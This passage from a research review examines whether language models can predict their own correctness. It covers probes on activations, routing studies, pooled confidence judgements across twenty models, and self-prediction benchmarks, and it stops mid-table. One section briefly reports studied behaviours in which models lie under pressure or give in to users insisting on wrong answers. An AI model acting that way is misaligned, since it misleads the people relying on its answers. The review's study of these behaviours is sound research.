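Grading errors are also more common among the disputed questions. Two models agree on most questions, so a wrong grade for one of them usually turns an agreement into a false dispute. Random errors pull every probe's score towards 0.5, which would make the measured advantage smaller than the real one. Systematic errors could make it larger. For example, if one model tends to open with a long preamble and reaches its 32-token limit before it names the answer, its own activations might predict this well. The probe would then have private information about the model's style rather than about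 whether the model knows the fact.

Models' track records on each type of task may explain many of the more stable differences between them. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* found 29 questions that the best single model failed in at least one of two runs and some other model answered correctly in both. Choosing one model in advance for each type of task fixed 21 of them. The questions covered several types of task, so this method would probably fix a smaller share within a single trivia collection.

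A router chooses which of several models should answer a question, so it has to predict which of them will get it right. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that many of them reach about the same accuracy, far below what perfect choices would give. More training data, larger text encoders and full fine-tuning added only 1.24 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that routers learn the models' general strengths but have difficulty predicting which model will succeed on a particular hard question.

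*LLMRouterBench* (2026) looked at the 410 questions in its test set that at most three of the candidate models answered correctly. Two leading routers were right on only 24.6% and 23.2% of them.

These failures show that it is hard to predict from a question's text which models will get it right and which will get it wrong. They don't show whether the outcome depends on the models' internal states or on luck, because the prediction would be equally hard either way. Such questions are common. *LLM Router* (2026) reports that in a pool of frontier models, 61.5% of the questions had at least one right and one wrong answer. This is much higher than the 20% to 25% for pairs of models because only one model in the pool has to differ from the rest, and because the benchmarks were hard.

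### Holding difficulty fixed in larger models

Nobody appears to have repeated the disagreement test independently, and the largest model tested has 32 billion parameters. The evidence is also correlational. Ashuach and colleagues suggest changing the model's activations along the probe's direction to see whether accuracy changes too.

The closest test on larger models is in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They tested two Gemini models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B on nine benchmarks covering reasoning, code, images and agent tasks. For each model, they measured a question's difficulty by how many of the other three models had solved it, then compared the model's right and wrong answers only among equally difficult questions.

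The models' stated confidence predicted correctness almost as well with difficulty held fixed, with an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.77 on all questions. The AUROC did not fall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but it fell from 0.85 to 0.75 on the competition problems of OlympiadBench.

This design avoids the handicap described above. Within each group, the other models' results are fixed, so knowing them neither helps nor misleads. In the example with 100 questions, the outsider that knew only B's results would score 0.5 if comparisons were made separately for the questions B got right and the questions B got wrong.

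But the design doesn't fully remove the effect of shared difficulty. In the same example, the predictor that knew only shared difficulty would score a perfect 1.0 within each of those groups. Using three reference models instead of one sorts questions into finer groups, but questions that all three solved can still differ in difficulty. Zhang and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that difficulty contributes nothing to the comparison.

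The model in this study also gave its confidence after solving the task and reflecting on its solution, so that confidence could be based on visible signs of problems in the solution. This probably explains most of the contrast with the probes, which used only the question.

The same study tests whether a model's own track record predicts its correctness better than another model's record does. Its method, XCONF, looks up 50 earlier tasks that resemble the new one and on which the model stated a similar confidence, and calculates how often the model was right. It then shows the model examples from this record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages the two numbers. With difficulty held fixed, the average had an AUROC of 0.79, 0.05 higher than stated confidence alone. Replacing the model's record with another model's record on the same tasks lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of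 six datasets. The drop was largest on BBEH, a set of very hard reasoning puzzles, where the models' errors agreed least. This is evidence that the record contains information specific to the model, but an outsider with the same record and stated confidences could look up the same success rates.

Once an answer has been written, another model's activations can be as informative as those of the model that wrote it. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) trained detectors to find where a false statement begins in generated text. On text by Mistral 7B, one type of detector scored 0.242 using a smaller outside model's activations and 0.221 using Mistral's own. Another type scored 0.227 with the outside model and 0.172 with Mistral.

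## Tracking correctness or tracking consistency

On disputed factual questions, a model's own activations predict its success slightly better than another model's do. The extra information could reflect whether the answer is right, or only how consistently the model gives it. These differ whenever a model consistently gives a wrong answer.

Suppose a question has four options, and a model puts 95% of its probability on one wrong option and splits the other 5% evenly. The right option gets 1.7%, so the model's accuracy on this question, as Yax and colleagues define it, is 0.017. Output consistency is

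$$1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\log p_i,$$

where *M* is the number of options, *p*ᵢ is the probability of option *i*, and *H* is the entropy, which is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly. Here *H* is 0.253 and log 4 is 1.386, so consistency is 0.82. If the 95% were on the right option, accuracy would be 0.95 and consistency would still be 0.82.

Such cases are a minority, so consistency usually works as a stand-in for correctness. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that the entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answers averaged 0.41 on questions it got right and 0.98 on those it got wrong. The standard deviations were 0.41 and 0.33, so the two groups overlap a good deal.

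A predictor can make a sensible forecast of a model's accuracy from how the model spreads its probability across the options, even if it can't tell which option is right. If the model is calibrated, so that options it gives a probability of *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time, its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Probability on the right option | Probability on the wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency | Best forecast from the spread alone |
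|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.7% each | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 50% on one | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 25% each | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1.7% | 95% on one, 1.7% on the others | 0.017 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The forecast rises with consistency and never falls below 0.25, which is chance level. It is badly wrong only in the last row.

### Ten models and five sets of questions

Yax and colleagues tested whether a trained score tracks correctness or consistency. They took ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families and trained each to predict its accuracy before answering, using LoRA adapters and a linear head on the last layer. The models had to answer without writing any reasoning.

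Two of the five datasets were versions of MMLU-Pro, one with four options per question and one with ten. A third was MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions with four options. The other two were sets of generated arithmetic problems such as 48,213 × 87, again one with four options and one with ten. The options for each arithmetic problem generally had the same first and last digits, so the models could not eliminate any by a rough estimate.

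The researchers split each dataset by topic. The medical heads never trained on ophthalmology, physiology or skin diseases, and the MMLU-Pro heads never trained on computer science, history or philosophy. The arithmetic heads never trained on multiplication by a one-digit number, but this topic was much closer to their training data, which included multiplication by longer numbers, as well as addition and subtraction of one-digit numbers.

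Before training, the models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test topics. After training, the head's score had a correlation of 0.73. Some of this gain may come from the change in how confidence was measured. The untrained models had to write a percentage, and even the chat models got the request as raw text, not in their usual chat format. A linear head trained on the frozen models would have been a better baseline, since such heads often do well without fine-tuning.

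For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical test topics, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.81 and with consistency at 0.94. Plotted against accuracy, the scores formed a U because they were high for questions the model reliably got right and also for many it reliably got wrong. No score was below 0.25, although the model's accuracy was below 0.25 on many questions.

The U and the floor at 0.25 match the predictions in the table above for a head that can detect how the answer probabilities are spread but not which option is right. A head that tracks consistency may therefore be predicting accuracy as well as it can with the information it has, and has not necessarily learned the wrong target.

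On four-option arithmetic, the same model's score correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. The head gave low scores even to some questions that the model answered consistently. Across the ten models, the score's correlation with accuracy was 0.27 higher than its correlation with consistency on the arithmetic sets, and 0.12 lower on the other three sets.

### Close to the training data and far from it

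To find out whether arithmetic itself makes the difference, Yax and colleagues tested every head on all five datasets. They repeated the experiment with the head halfway through the network. Each figure below is the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, so a negative number means the score correlates more strongly with consistency.

| Head trained on | Tested on | Head on last layer | Head halfway |
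|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 | +0.01 |
| Arithmetic | MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA | All five datasets | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Heads trained on arithmetic tracked consistency when tested on medicine or general science. Heads trained on medicine or general science tracked consistency on every subject, including arithmetic. So a score tracks accuracy only when the test questions resemble the training questions. The differences don't measure how well a score predicts accuracy or consistency, so a head could have a difference of −0.14 and predict both poorly.

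The researchers then used an embedding model to measure how far each of the 38,581 test questions was from the 100 nearest questions in each training set. The further away a question was, the closer the score tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Part of this trend probably repeats the comparison between datasets, because arithmetic problems are similar to one another but not to most other questions.

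The two patterns also appeared at different times. On every dataset, the score's correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed steady. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the score later followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test topics. By then the heads were memorizing the grades of individual questions. Training for this analysis went through the medical data eight times instead of once, which encourages memorization. On arithmetic, the score almost immediately began to follow accuracy more closely than consistency, on both training and test questions.

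A model computes its answer probabilities from its last activations, so a head that reads those activations might pick up consistency easily. The experiment with the head halfway through the network tests this explanation. The medical scores of Qwen3.5-9B still had a correlation of 0.88 with consistency and 0.76 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the scores lost most of their ability to track accuracy. Across all models and datasets, the average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

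### First-person and third-person knowledge

Yax and colleagues interpret consistency tracking as first-person self-knowledge, in which the model detects how concentrated its own beliefs are. It can do this for any question, which would explain why the ability appears early and carries over to new subjects. They interpret accuracy tracking as third-person knowledge of the model's track record, which an outside observer could also learn.

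The third-person account fits the memorized grades on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. It fits arithmetic less well, because all the test problems were of one kind, so a record of success by topic would give them all the same score. The tuned network could use the size of the numbers to separate easy problems from hard ones, but it might also have learned to do the multiplication and so recognize when the original model favours a wrong option. If so, some predictions that seem to rest on a record of past success come from checking the answer. This would also explain why the head halfway through the network fails on arithmetic. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, cite earlier work in which small models completed arithmetic only in their higher layers.

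The evidence for the first-person account has a larger gap. Consistency also varies with shared difficulty, so a score that follows consistency could be following difficulty instead. The obvious check is whether a model's score matches its own consistency better than it matches another model's. The study doesn't include this comparison in its main results or appendices, although all ten models answered the same test questions. The distance analysis can't replace it, because it averages accuracy, consistency and score over all ten models. The average score would follow the average consistency even if each model's score depended only on shared difficulty.

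Other evidence suggests that consistency is partly shared across models. Bao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.55 between one model's instability on a problem and the problem's difficulty for other models. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compared how certain different models were of their first answers. Gemma 3 27B was completely certain on about 90% of questions, while Olmo 3.1 32B and Mistral 3.2 24B were completely certain on 20% to 30%. Despite this difference, the models tended to be most certain on economics questions from MMLU-Pro and least certain on business questions, with medical questions in between.

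A correlation of 0.94 is still hard to explain by shared difficulty alone. The model's consistency would have to follow shared difficulty almost perfectly, and a figure like 0.55 makes that unlikely, even allowing for noise. So the score probably contains model-specific information. The tuned network began as a copy of the answering model, so it can compute which option the original would favour and how strongly.

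An older experiment found a similar pattern without fine-tuning the language model. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the entropy over the groups. They trained one linear probe to predict whether this entropy was high or low, and another to predict whether the answer was right. The probe trained on correctness did better on the kind of question it was trained on, while the probe trained on entropy generalized better to new datasets.

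The entropy probe was trained without correctness labels, so it could not have learned which topics the model fails on. Kossen and colleagues argue that entropy should be easier to read from the activations because it is a property of the model, whereas truth depends on facts outside it. They could predict entropy even from activations before the first word of the answer. This result supports the finding that consistency generalizes better, but like the later study, it does not establish how much of the consistency is specific to one model.

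### Wrong answers that look like recall

When a model firmly gives a wrong answer, it might still contain some trace of the error that its answer probabilities don't show. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces inside Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked the models for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of 12,293 people and sorted the wrong answers by how the models had produced them.

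Their example is Barack Obama, who began his political career in Chicago but was born in Honolulu. If "Obama" often appears near "Chicago" in a model's training data, the model may name Chicago as his birthplace. This mistake differs from inventing a birthplace for someone who hardly appears in the data.

To separate the two, the researchers blocked information from passing from the person's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated, meaning it came from something the model had linked to that person, if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. For Llama, this gave 1,406 associated errors, 7,381 other errors and 3,506 correct answers.

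Associated errors looked much like correct recall inside the model. The model represented the name about as strongly, passed on about as much information from it, and concentrated its answer probabilities similarly. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

| Predictor | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
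| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On the other errors, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93, but page views reached 0.87 without any access to the model, which is 86% of the probe's margin over guessing. These errors are detectable mostly because the person is obscure, and obscurity is a clear case of shared difficulty. The probe's score is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than an AUROC that high would usually be.

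Cheang and colleagues also trained the models to refuse questions they would get wrong. After training on the other errors, Llama refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish these two groups. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for such questions to only 33%.

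The researchers conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or not. This is a little too strong, because the probe's 0.69 is well above chance (for Mistral it was 0.63). The sorting also favours the conclusion, because associated errors by definition depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, so they had to resemble correct recall in at least that respect. However, the researchers found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation.

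*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) concludes, more optimistically, that simple linear directions in the activations separate correct from incorrect recall as the model generates its answer. Both findings can hold if most errors in a dataset are about obscure facts. In the data of Cheang and colleagues, associated errors were 29% of all errors about the most popular people but only about 1% of errors about the least popular. A test on obscure people would therefore contain hardly any associated errors, though users are likely to meet them when they ask about well-known subjects.

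### A judgement formed after the answer

The predictors that Yax and colleagues studied made their predictions before the model answered. A separate evaluation after the answer, as in the second-order account of confidence, could in principle reject an answer the model had been sure of. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. The model answered each question, was given its answer again to label as correct or incorrect, and then gave a second answer.

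The model approved 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.986, and with 0.958 on wrong answers alone. The model had not yet read the request to check its answer at that point, so it had largely formed its verdict already. For wrong answers, the probability of the answer's tokens barely predicted whether the model would notice the mistake, so it did not simply flag the answers it had been hesitant about.

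The activations also seem to influence the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the answer in the prompt, the model could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations in a middle layer, at the line break alone, recovered about 74% of this ability.

So the activations after an answer contain information beyond how settled the answer is. The researchers also checked whether the signal merely reflected how hard a question was for Gemma. They estimated P(IK) from 20 sampled answers per question and added it to a baseline that included stated confidence and the model's verdict. Adding the probe's score still raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether the model would change its answer, and from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the second answer would be right.

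This is a stronger control than shared difficulty alone, because Gemma's own success rate on a question also reflects what is peculiar to Gemma. The result shows that the signal concerns the particular answer as well as the question, but the researchers did not test another model's activations, so the signal may or may not be private to Gemma. They also report that this probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of a probe for P(IK). This is weak evidence that the two are independent, because perpendicular probes can still have correlated outputs when the activations themselves are correlated.

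The signal also correlated much more strongly with the model's verdict (0.91) than with whether the answer was correct (0.46). Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it indicates which mistakes the model has the knowledge to fix. For the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe had an AUROC of only 0.61 in predicting whether the new answer would be right, though the model's stated confidence and other outward signs did no better than chance.

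Another part of the experiment used wrong answers written by GPT-4o. The prompt attributed every answer, including Gemma's own, to an unnamed candidate. Gemma approved 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers from GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of unrelated ones. Since the prompt did not identify Gemma's answers as its own, a bias toward its own answers is unlikely to explain the 59%. More likely, Gemma checked its answers against the same beliefs that had produced them. Gemma could answer most of the questions correctly, so it had correct answers to compare with GPT-4o's wrong ones.

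*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* finds a similar gap in models' stated confidence. Models first stated a confidence and later chose whether to show their answer to a user or withdraw it. In nearly all tests of four models that answered without reasoning, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC up to 0.26 higher. The part of stated confidence not explained by the answer's token probabilities still predicted the choice but barely predicted correctness. These models had no confidence training. Training on grades might strengthen the link with correctness, but rewarding accurate confidence can't give a model information it lacks.

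### Errors the model holds firmly

Suppose a model is equally settled on 100 answers, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and nothing else in its state distinguishes them. Any score computed from that state will be the same for all 100 answers. The best score is 0.9, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify the 10 errors. More training can't change this unless it gives the model new information.

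Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how close real predictors come to this limit. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. As Qwen2.5 and Llama models got larger, self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, while other errors became much rarer. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors.

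The table gives the range of AUROCs for four models on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. All the methods ran after the model had answered.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| P(True), untrained | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
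| The same probe combined with one on another model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

Entropy fails on self-consistent errors because these are, by definition, errors on which the samples agree. The trained probes lose accuracy on these errors but stay well above chance, so "too consistent to detect" overstates the problem for them. They must be using something besides consistency, such as the kind of question or whether the answer fits the question.

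Much of that information is also available from other models. For Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on the model's own activations detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.825. A probe on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a model less than half the size, reached 0.813 when that model was given the same questions and answers. With Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.874. A predictor's ability to detect self-consistent errors therefore seems to depend little on access to the model that made them.

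A second model helps only if it doesn't share the mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on just 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a self-consistent one. Results from multiple-choice tests are less encouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices, and more accurate models agreed more often. The 60% figure is so much higher than 9.6% partly because it counts only questions that both models missed.

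In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When most models give the same wrong answer, their agreement makes it look more reliable, and finding the error requires checking the law itself.

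## Comparing many models at once

The tests on disputed questions compared a few models, most of them small. Other researchers have surveyed many models, mostly without confidence training, and their results show the starting point for such training. The surveys also provide a population baseline, which predicts one model's results from other models' results or judgements. This baseline captures which questions are difficult for models in general, so a predictor has model-specific information only if it adds to what the baseline already predicts.

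### Twenty models and one scale of difficulty

Moran and Whiting, of Pareto AI, tested 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six sets of 421 to 1,000 questions each: general knowledge (SQuAD without its passages), MMLU-Pro, legal reasoning, two sets of competition mathematics, and scientific programming. Before attempting a question, each model predicted, yes or no, whether it could answer it.

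Yes/no answers are hard to compare across models because some models answer yes much more readily than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions from easiest to hardest in the same order, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 30. They give the same answer to only 50 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is 0.33. A tetrachoric correlation assumes that each answer depends on a continuous level of confidence, and that the model answers yes when this level passes a threshold. It estimates the correlation between the underlying levels, which is 1 in this example.

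Factor analysis looks for a few underlying scales that would explain the correlations between all pairs of models. If one scale explains most of the variation, the models rank questions by difficulty in much the same way and differ mainly in their thresholds.

On general knowledge, one factor explained about 55% of the variation in confidence, far more than any other factor. MMLU-Pro also had one dominant factor, though a weaker one, and legal reasoning had two factors that were stronger than expected by chance. The method worked badly for mathematics and programming, where the data violated its assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

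Moran and Whiting attribute part of the unexplained 45% to models that answer yes to almost everything or almost nothing, whose correlations are hard to estimate. But some of it could also come from models correctly predicting their own strengths, which factor analysis cannot distinguish from noise.

The thresholds were fairly stable. A model that said yes unusually often on one set of questions tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5. Google's Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. A model's general tendency to say yes is probably the easiest thing to change by rewarding stated confidence, since the model can lower its confidence on every question without learning anything new about individual questions.

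### When one model is more confident than another

To find out whether the unexplained part contained self-knowledge, Moran and Whiting measured what they call pairwise calibration. If two models' judgements reflect their own abilities, the more confident model should have the advantage. For example, Claude should do better than Gemini on questions that Claude says it can answer and Gemini says it can't. For every pair of models, they correlated the difference in confidence with the difference in results across all the questions, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

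The average was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on Omni-MATH, the harder of the two mathematics sets. Both were slightly higher than chance would produce.

For comparison, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping every judgement with its result. Each model's calibration did not change, but the models were no longer compared on the same easy and hard questions, so their calibration couldn't cancel out. The correlations were much higher after shuffling, except on MATH, the easier mathematics set. This suggests that most of the useful information in the models' judgements was a shared estimate of question difficulty.

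Even the small remaining correlation may come from shared difficulty. If one model always predicts that it will fail, and always does, then the differences in confidence and results between it and a second model are just the second model's own confidence and results. Any ability the second model has to tell easy questions from hard ones will then look like pairwise calibration. The same happens to a lesser degree whenever one model is more accurate than the other. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared on every set except MATH.

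This is good evidence against a large individual signal in the models' yes/no judgements. It doesn't conflict with the probe results of Ashuach and colleagues, who also found only a very weak signal on disputed factual questions. A yes/no answer can't express degrees, so it could easily lose a signal that weak. The survey also had no access to activations and didn't train any model to judge itself, so it doesn't directly test trained heads.

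The shared sense of difficulty was not very accurate either. On general knowledge, the main confidence factor had a correlation of 0.59 with the main factor in the models' actual results. The researchers then dropped questions where more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the models said yes, or where more than 90% or fewer than 10% answered correctly. The correlation fell to 0.23 on general knowledge and from 0.38 to 0.19 on MMLU-Pro. Part of the drop is expected, because removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation. Still, the models' shared sense of difficulty explains only about 5% of the variation in how hard the remaining general knowledge questions were for them.

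### Why mathematics looked different

On MATH, the average pairwise correlation was 0.072, though some pairs exceeded 0.3. The effect remained among pairs with similar accuracy. These results may suggest individual self-knowledge.

Moran and Whiting then divided the models into those with special training in step-by-step reasoning and those without. The signal came almost entirely from pairs with one model of each kind, which had a median correlation of 0.129. Neither pairs of reasoning models nor pairs of models without this training showed a significant correlation. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models had often tried to solve it instead. A rule-based detector flagged these attempts by looking for features such as numbered steps and phrases that announce a solution.

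A model that has just worked through a problem has better evidence than one that has only read it, which explains the advantage in mixed pairs. The null result for pairs of reasoning models is harder to interpret because two strong models will often both succeed on MATH, leaving few questions where a difference in confidence could correspond to a difference in results.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found a much stronger signal with task difficulty held fixed, partly because their models stated their confidence after solving the task.

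### The pooled judgement as a baseline

One yes or no per question is a noisy measure, so Moran and Whiting also chose a typical model for each set (two for general knowledge) and asked it 20 times about each question. They used the share of yes answers to predict whether the model would be right. They compared this with the pooled judgement, the share of all the models that said yes when asked once. They also trained two simple classifiers on the model's graded answers. One used only features of the question, such as its length. The other also used features of the text the model wrote while judging its own ability, such as the number of hedging words. The table gives AUROCs.

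| Questions | Model | Its own judgement | Pooled judgement | Question features | Question and reasoning features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| Legal reasoning | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
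| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| Omni-MATH | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| Programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |

The pooled judgement did better in six of the seven cases and practically tied in the other. It therefore predicts a model's results better than most of these models predict their own, but the test covered only five of the 20 models.

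Two things other than a lack of self-knowledge could produce this result. Averaging many judgements removes noise, so the pooled judgement can be more accurate than that of a single model with some private information. The pool also included much stronger models than the ones being predicted. In mathematics, some of these had worked out the problem before replying, so their judgements partly reflect whether a solution was easy to find. Whatever the reason, the pooled judgement is a useful baseline for trained predictors. If a head trained on Claude 3 Haiku's grades reached an AUROC of 0.75 on these general-knowledge questions, it would only match the combined one-word judgements of 20 models that weren't trained for this task.

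The classifier that used the model's reasoning beat the model's own judgement in four of the seven cases. On every set, the model was more likely to be wrong when it reasoned for longer about whether it could answer. The classifier had an advantage because it learned from grades and the model did not, but the result shows that the model's text can contain information about correctness that its yes or no leaves out. Most of this information was specific to the kind of task. A classifier trained on one mathematics set worked fairly well on the other, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but transfer between mathematics and factual questions was close to chance. Training on grades could teach a model to use these signs, which would improve its judgement of itself using only information already in its text.

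### Ratings of effort and ability

"Can you answer this?" may also be the wrong question to ask a model. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks in areas such as coding, science and translation. After each answer, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10, including its confidence, the effort the task had taken, its ability to do the task, and how pleasant the task had been.

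Ratings of effort and ability generally predicted failure better than confidence did, while ratings of feelings such as pleasantness added very little. Effort worked best for reasoning tasks, and ability and confidence worked best for recalling facts. On the harder tasks, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 0.067 higher than confidence for commercial models and 0.089 higher for open ones. These gains are somewhat overstated because they compare confidence with whichever rating turned out best.

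Bhattacharyya and colleagues also trained small predictors that combined all seven ratings. On the harder tasks, the best kind raised the AUROC by 0.107 for commercial models and 0.169 for open ones, compared with a predictor that used confidence alone. Averaging the ratings made predictions worse, so much of the benefit came from using graded answers to learn how much weight to give each rating.

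These results don't require self-knowledge, and the researchers explicitly leave open whether the ratings reflect introspection. A task that takes a lot of effort is usually hard for other models too, and a model rates its effort after it has already written a long answer, which it can use as a clue. An effort rating is evidence of model-specific information only to the extent that it adds information to an outside rating of the task's difficulty. An untrained model's stated confidence understates what the model can report, so it is a weak baseline for measuring what confidence training adds.

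### A benchmark for predicting one's own behaviour

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can answer questions about their own behaviour, such as whether a small change to a prompt would change their answer. In self-accuracy, one of the nine main tasks, a model estimates the probability that it will answer a question correctly.

The prompt for this task usually reveals the correct answer, or the tests that a program must pass, so the model only has to predict whether it would have given that answer, without working out what is true. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 read a short story about two men in a clothing shop and had to say which of them was uninterested in fashion. It chose "not enough information" in all five attempts, but the answer in the key was one of the men. Even after seeing the key, the model gave itself a 60% chance of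 matching it. Revealing the answer seems to help only a little. Across six frontier models, the average score was 0.789 with the answer shown and 0.759 with it hidden, where a score is 1 minus the squared error.

Zeng and colleagues report skill, a model's score minus the score it would get by always predicting its actual average accuracy. They trained three models with reinforcement learning, either on one task at a time or on a mixture of all the tasks, and tested them on datasets not used in training.

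| Model | Self-accuracy, untrained | Self-accuracy, trained on it alone | Self-accuracy, trained on all tasks | Average of nine tasks, untrained → trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.048 | −0.015 | +0.026 | −0.007 → +0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.028 | −0.006 | −0.003 | +0.108 → +0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.012 | −0.029 | −0.044 | +0.080 → +0.127 |

Training improved the average over all tasks, but skill at self-accuracy stayed close to zero and fell for GPT-OSS-20B. Part of the average gain came from formatting, because the benchmark gives the worst possible score to a reply that a program can't read, and training taught the models to use the required format. The researchers estimate that better predictions account for 88% of the improvement in Qwen3-8B's raw scores, but only 45% for Llama and 38% for GPT-OSS-20B.

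These results look much worse than those of the confidence training described earlier, but the test is harsher. Skill depends on squared error, so a model that ranks questions well can still score below zero if its predictions are too high or too low overall. Llama also had only about 1,100 to 1,300 training examples per task. The self-accuracy training examples printed in the paper don't reveal the correct answer, so the test prompt was unfamiliar. The results show that brief training may not carry over to new datasets, though models may still be able to learn to predict their correctness.

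Zeng and colleagues also compared models that predicted their own behaviour with models that predicted another's. The models predicted how often a change to the prompt would alter the answer. Qwen3-8B sometimes predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, but Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B were each better at predicting themselves (average skill 0.127) than each other (0.076). The researchers conclude that self-prediction has no consistent advantage. The task doesn't involve correctness, and the pairs differ so much that neither result settles the question.

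### When training changes the behaviour

Training a model to predict whether it will be correct can also change how it answers, so labels taken from the original model may become outdated. Zeng and colleagues took most of their labels from the original model and found no significant difference when they updated the labels during training. They probably changed the models too little for outdated labels to matter.

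*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found larger changes. It covers behaviour in general, such as lying under pressure or giving in to a user who insists on a wrong answer. It covers correctness only in a control test, in which 12 model versions predicted their accuracy in different MMLU subjects.

For their training experiment, Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often a model endorses a statement when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". They fine-tuned four models on records of their own answers and measured the behaviour again. After training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so it had partly learned to describe its old behaviour. Gemma 4 31B changed less, and its predictions fitted its old and new behaviour equally well. Llama 3.3 70B changed the most, and Blandfort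 and Pawar write that it too partly describes its old behaviour. But their table shows the opposite pattern for Llama, with correlations of 0.93 for the new behaviour and 0.74 for the old, so either the text or the table is probably wrong.

This matters for a correctness predictor only if the tuned model also answers the questions, in which case researchers have to grade its new answers. ConfTuner's training, for example, slightly lowered Llama's accuracy.

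Training can also make a model's behaviour easier for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar checked for this with a population baseline, which predicts a model's behaviour using only the average behaviour of other models. The table shows how much each correlation with the model's behaviour changed after fine-tuning, on a test of whether an applicant's age, sex or race affects decisions about things like loans and jobs.

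| Model | Change in self-prediction | Change in population baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
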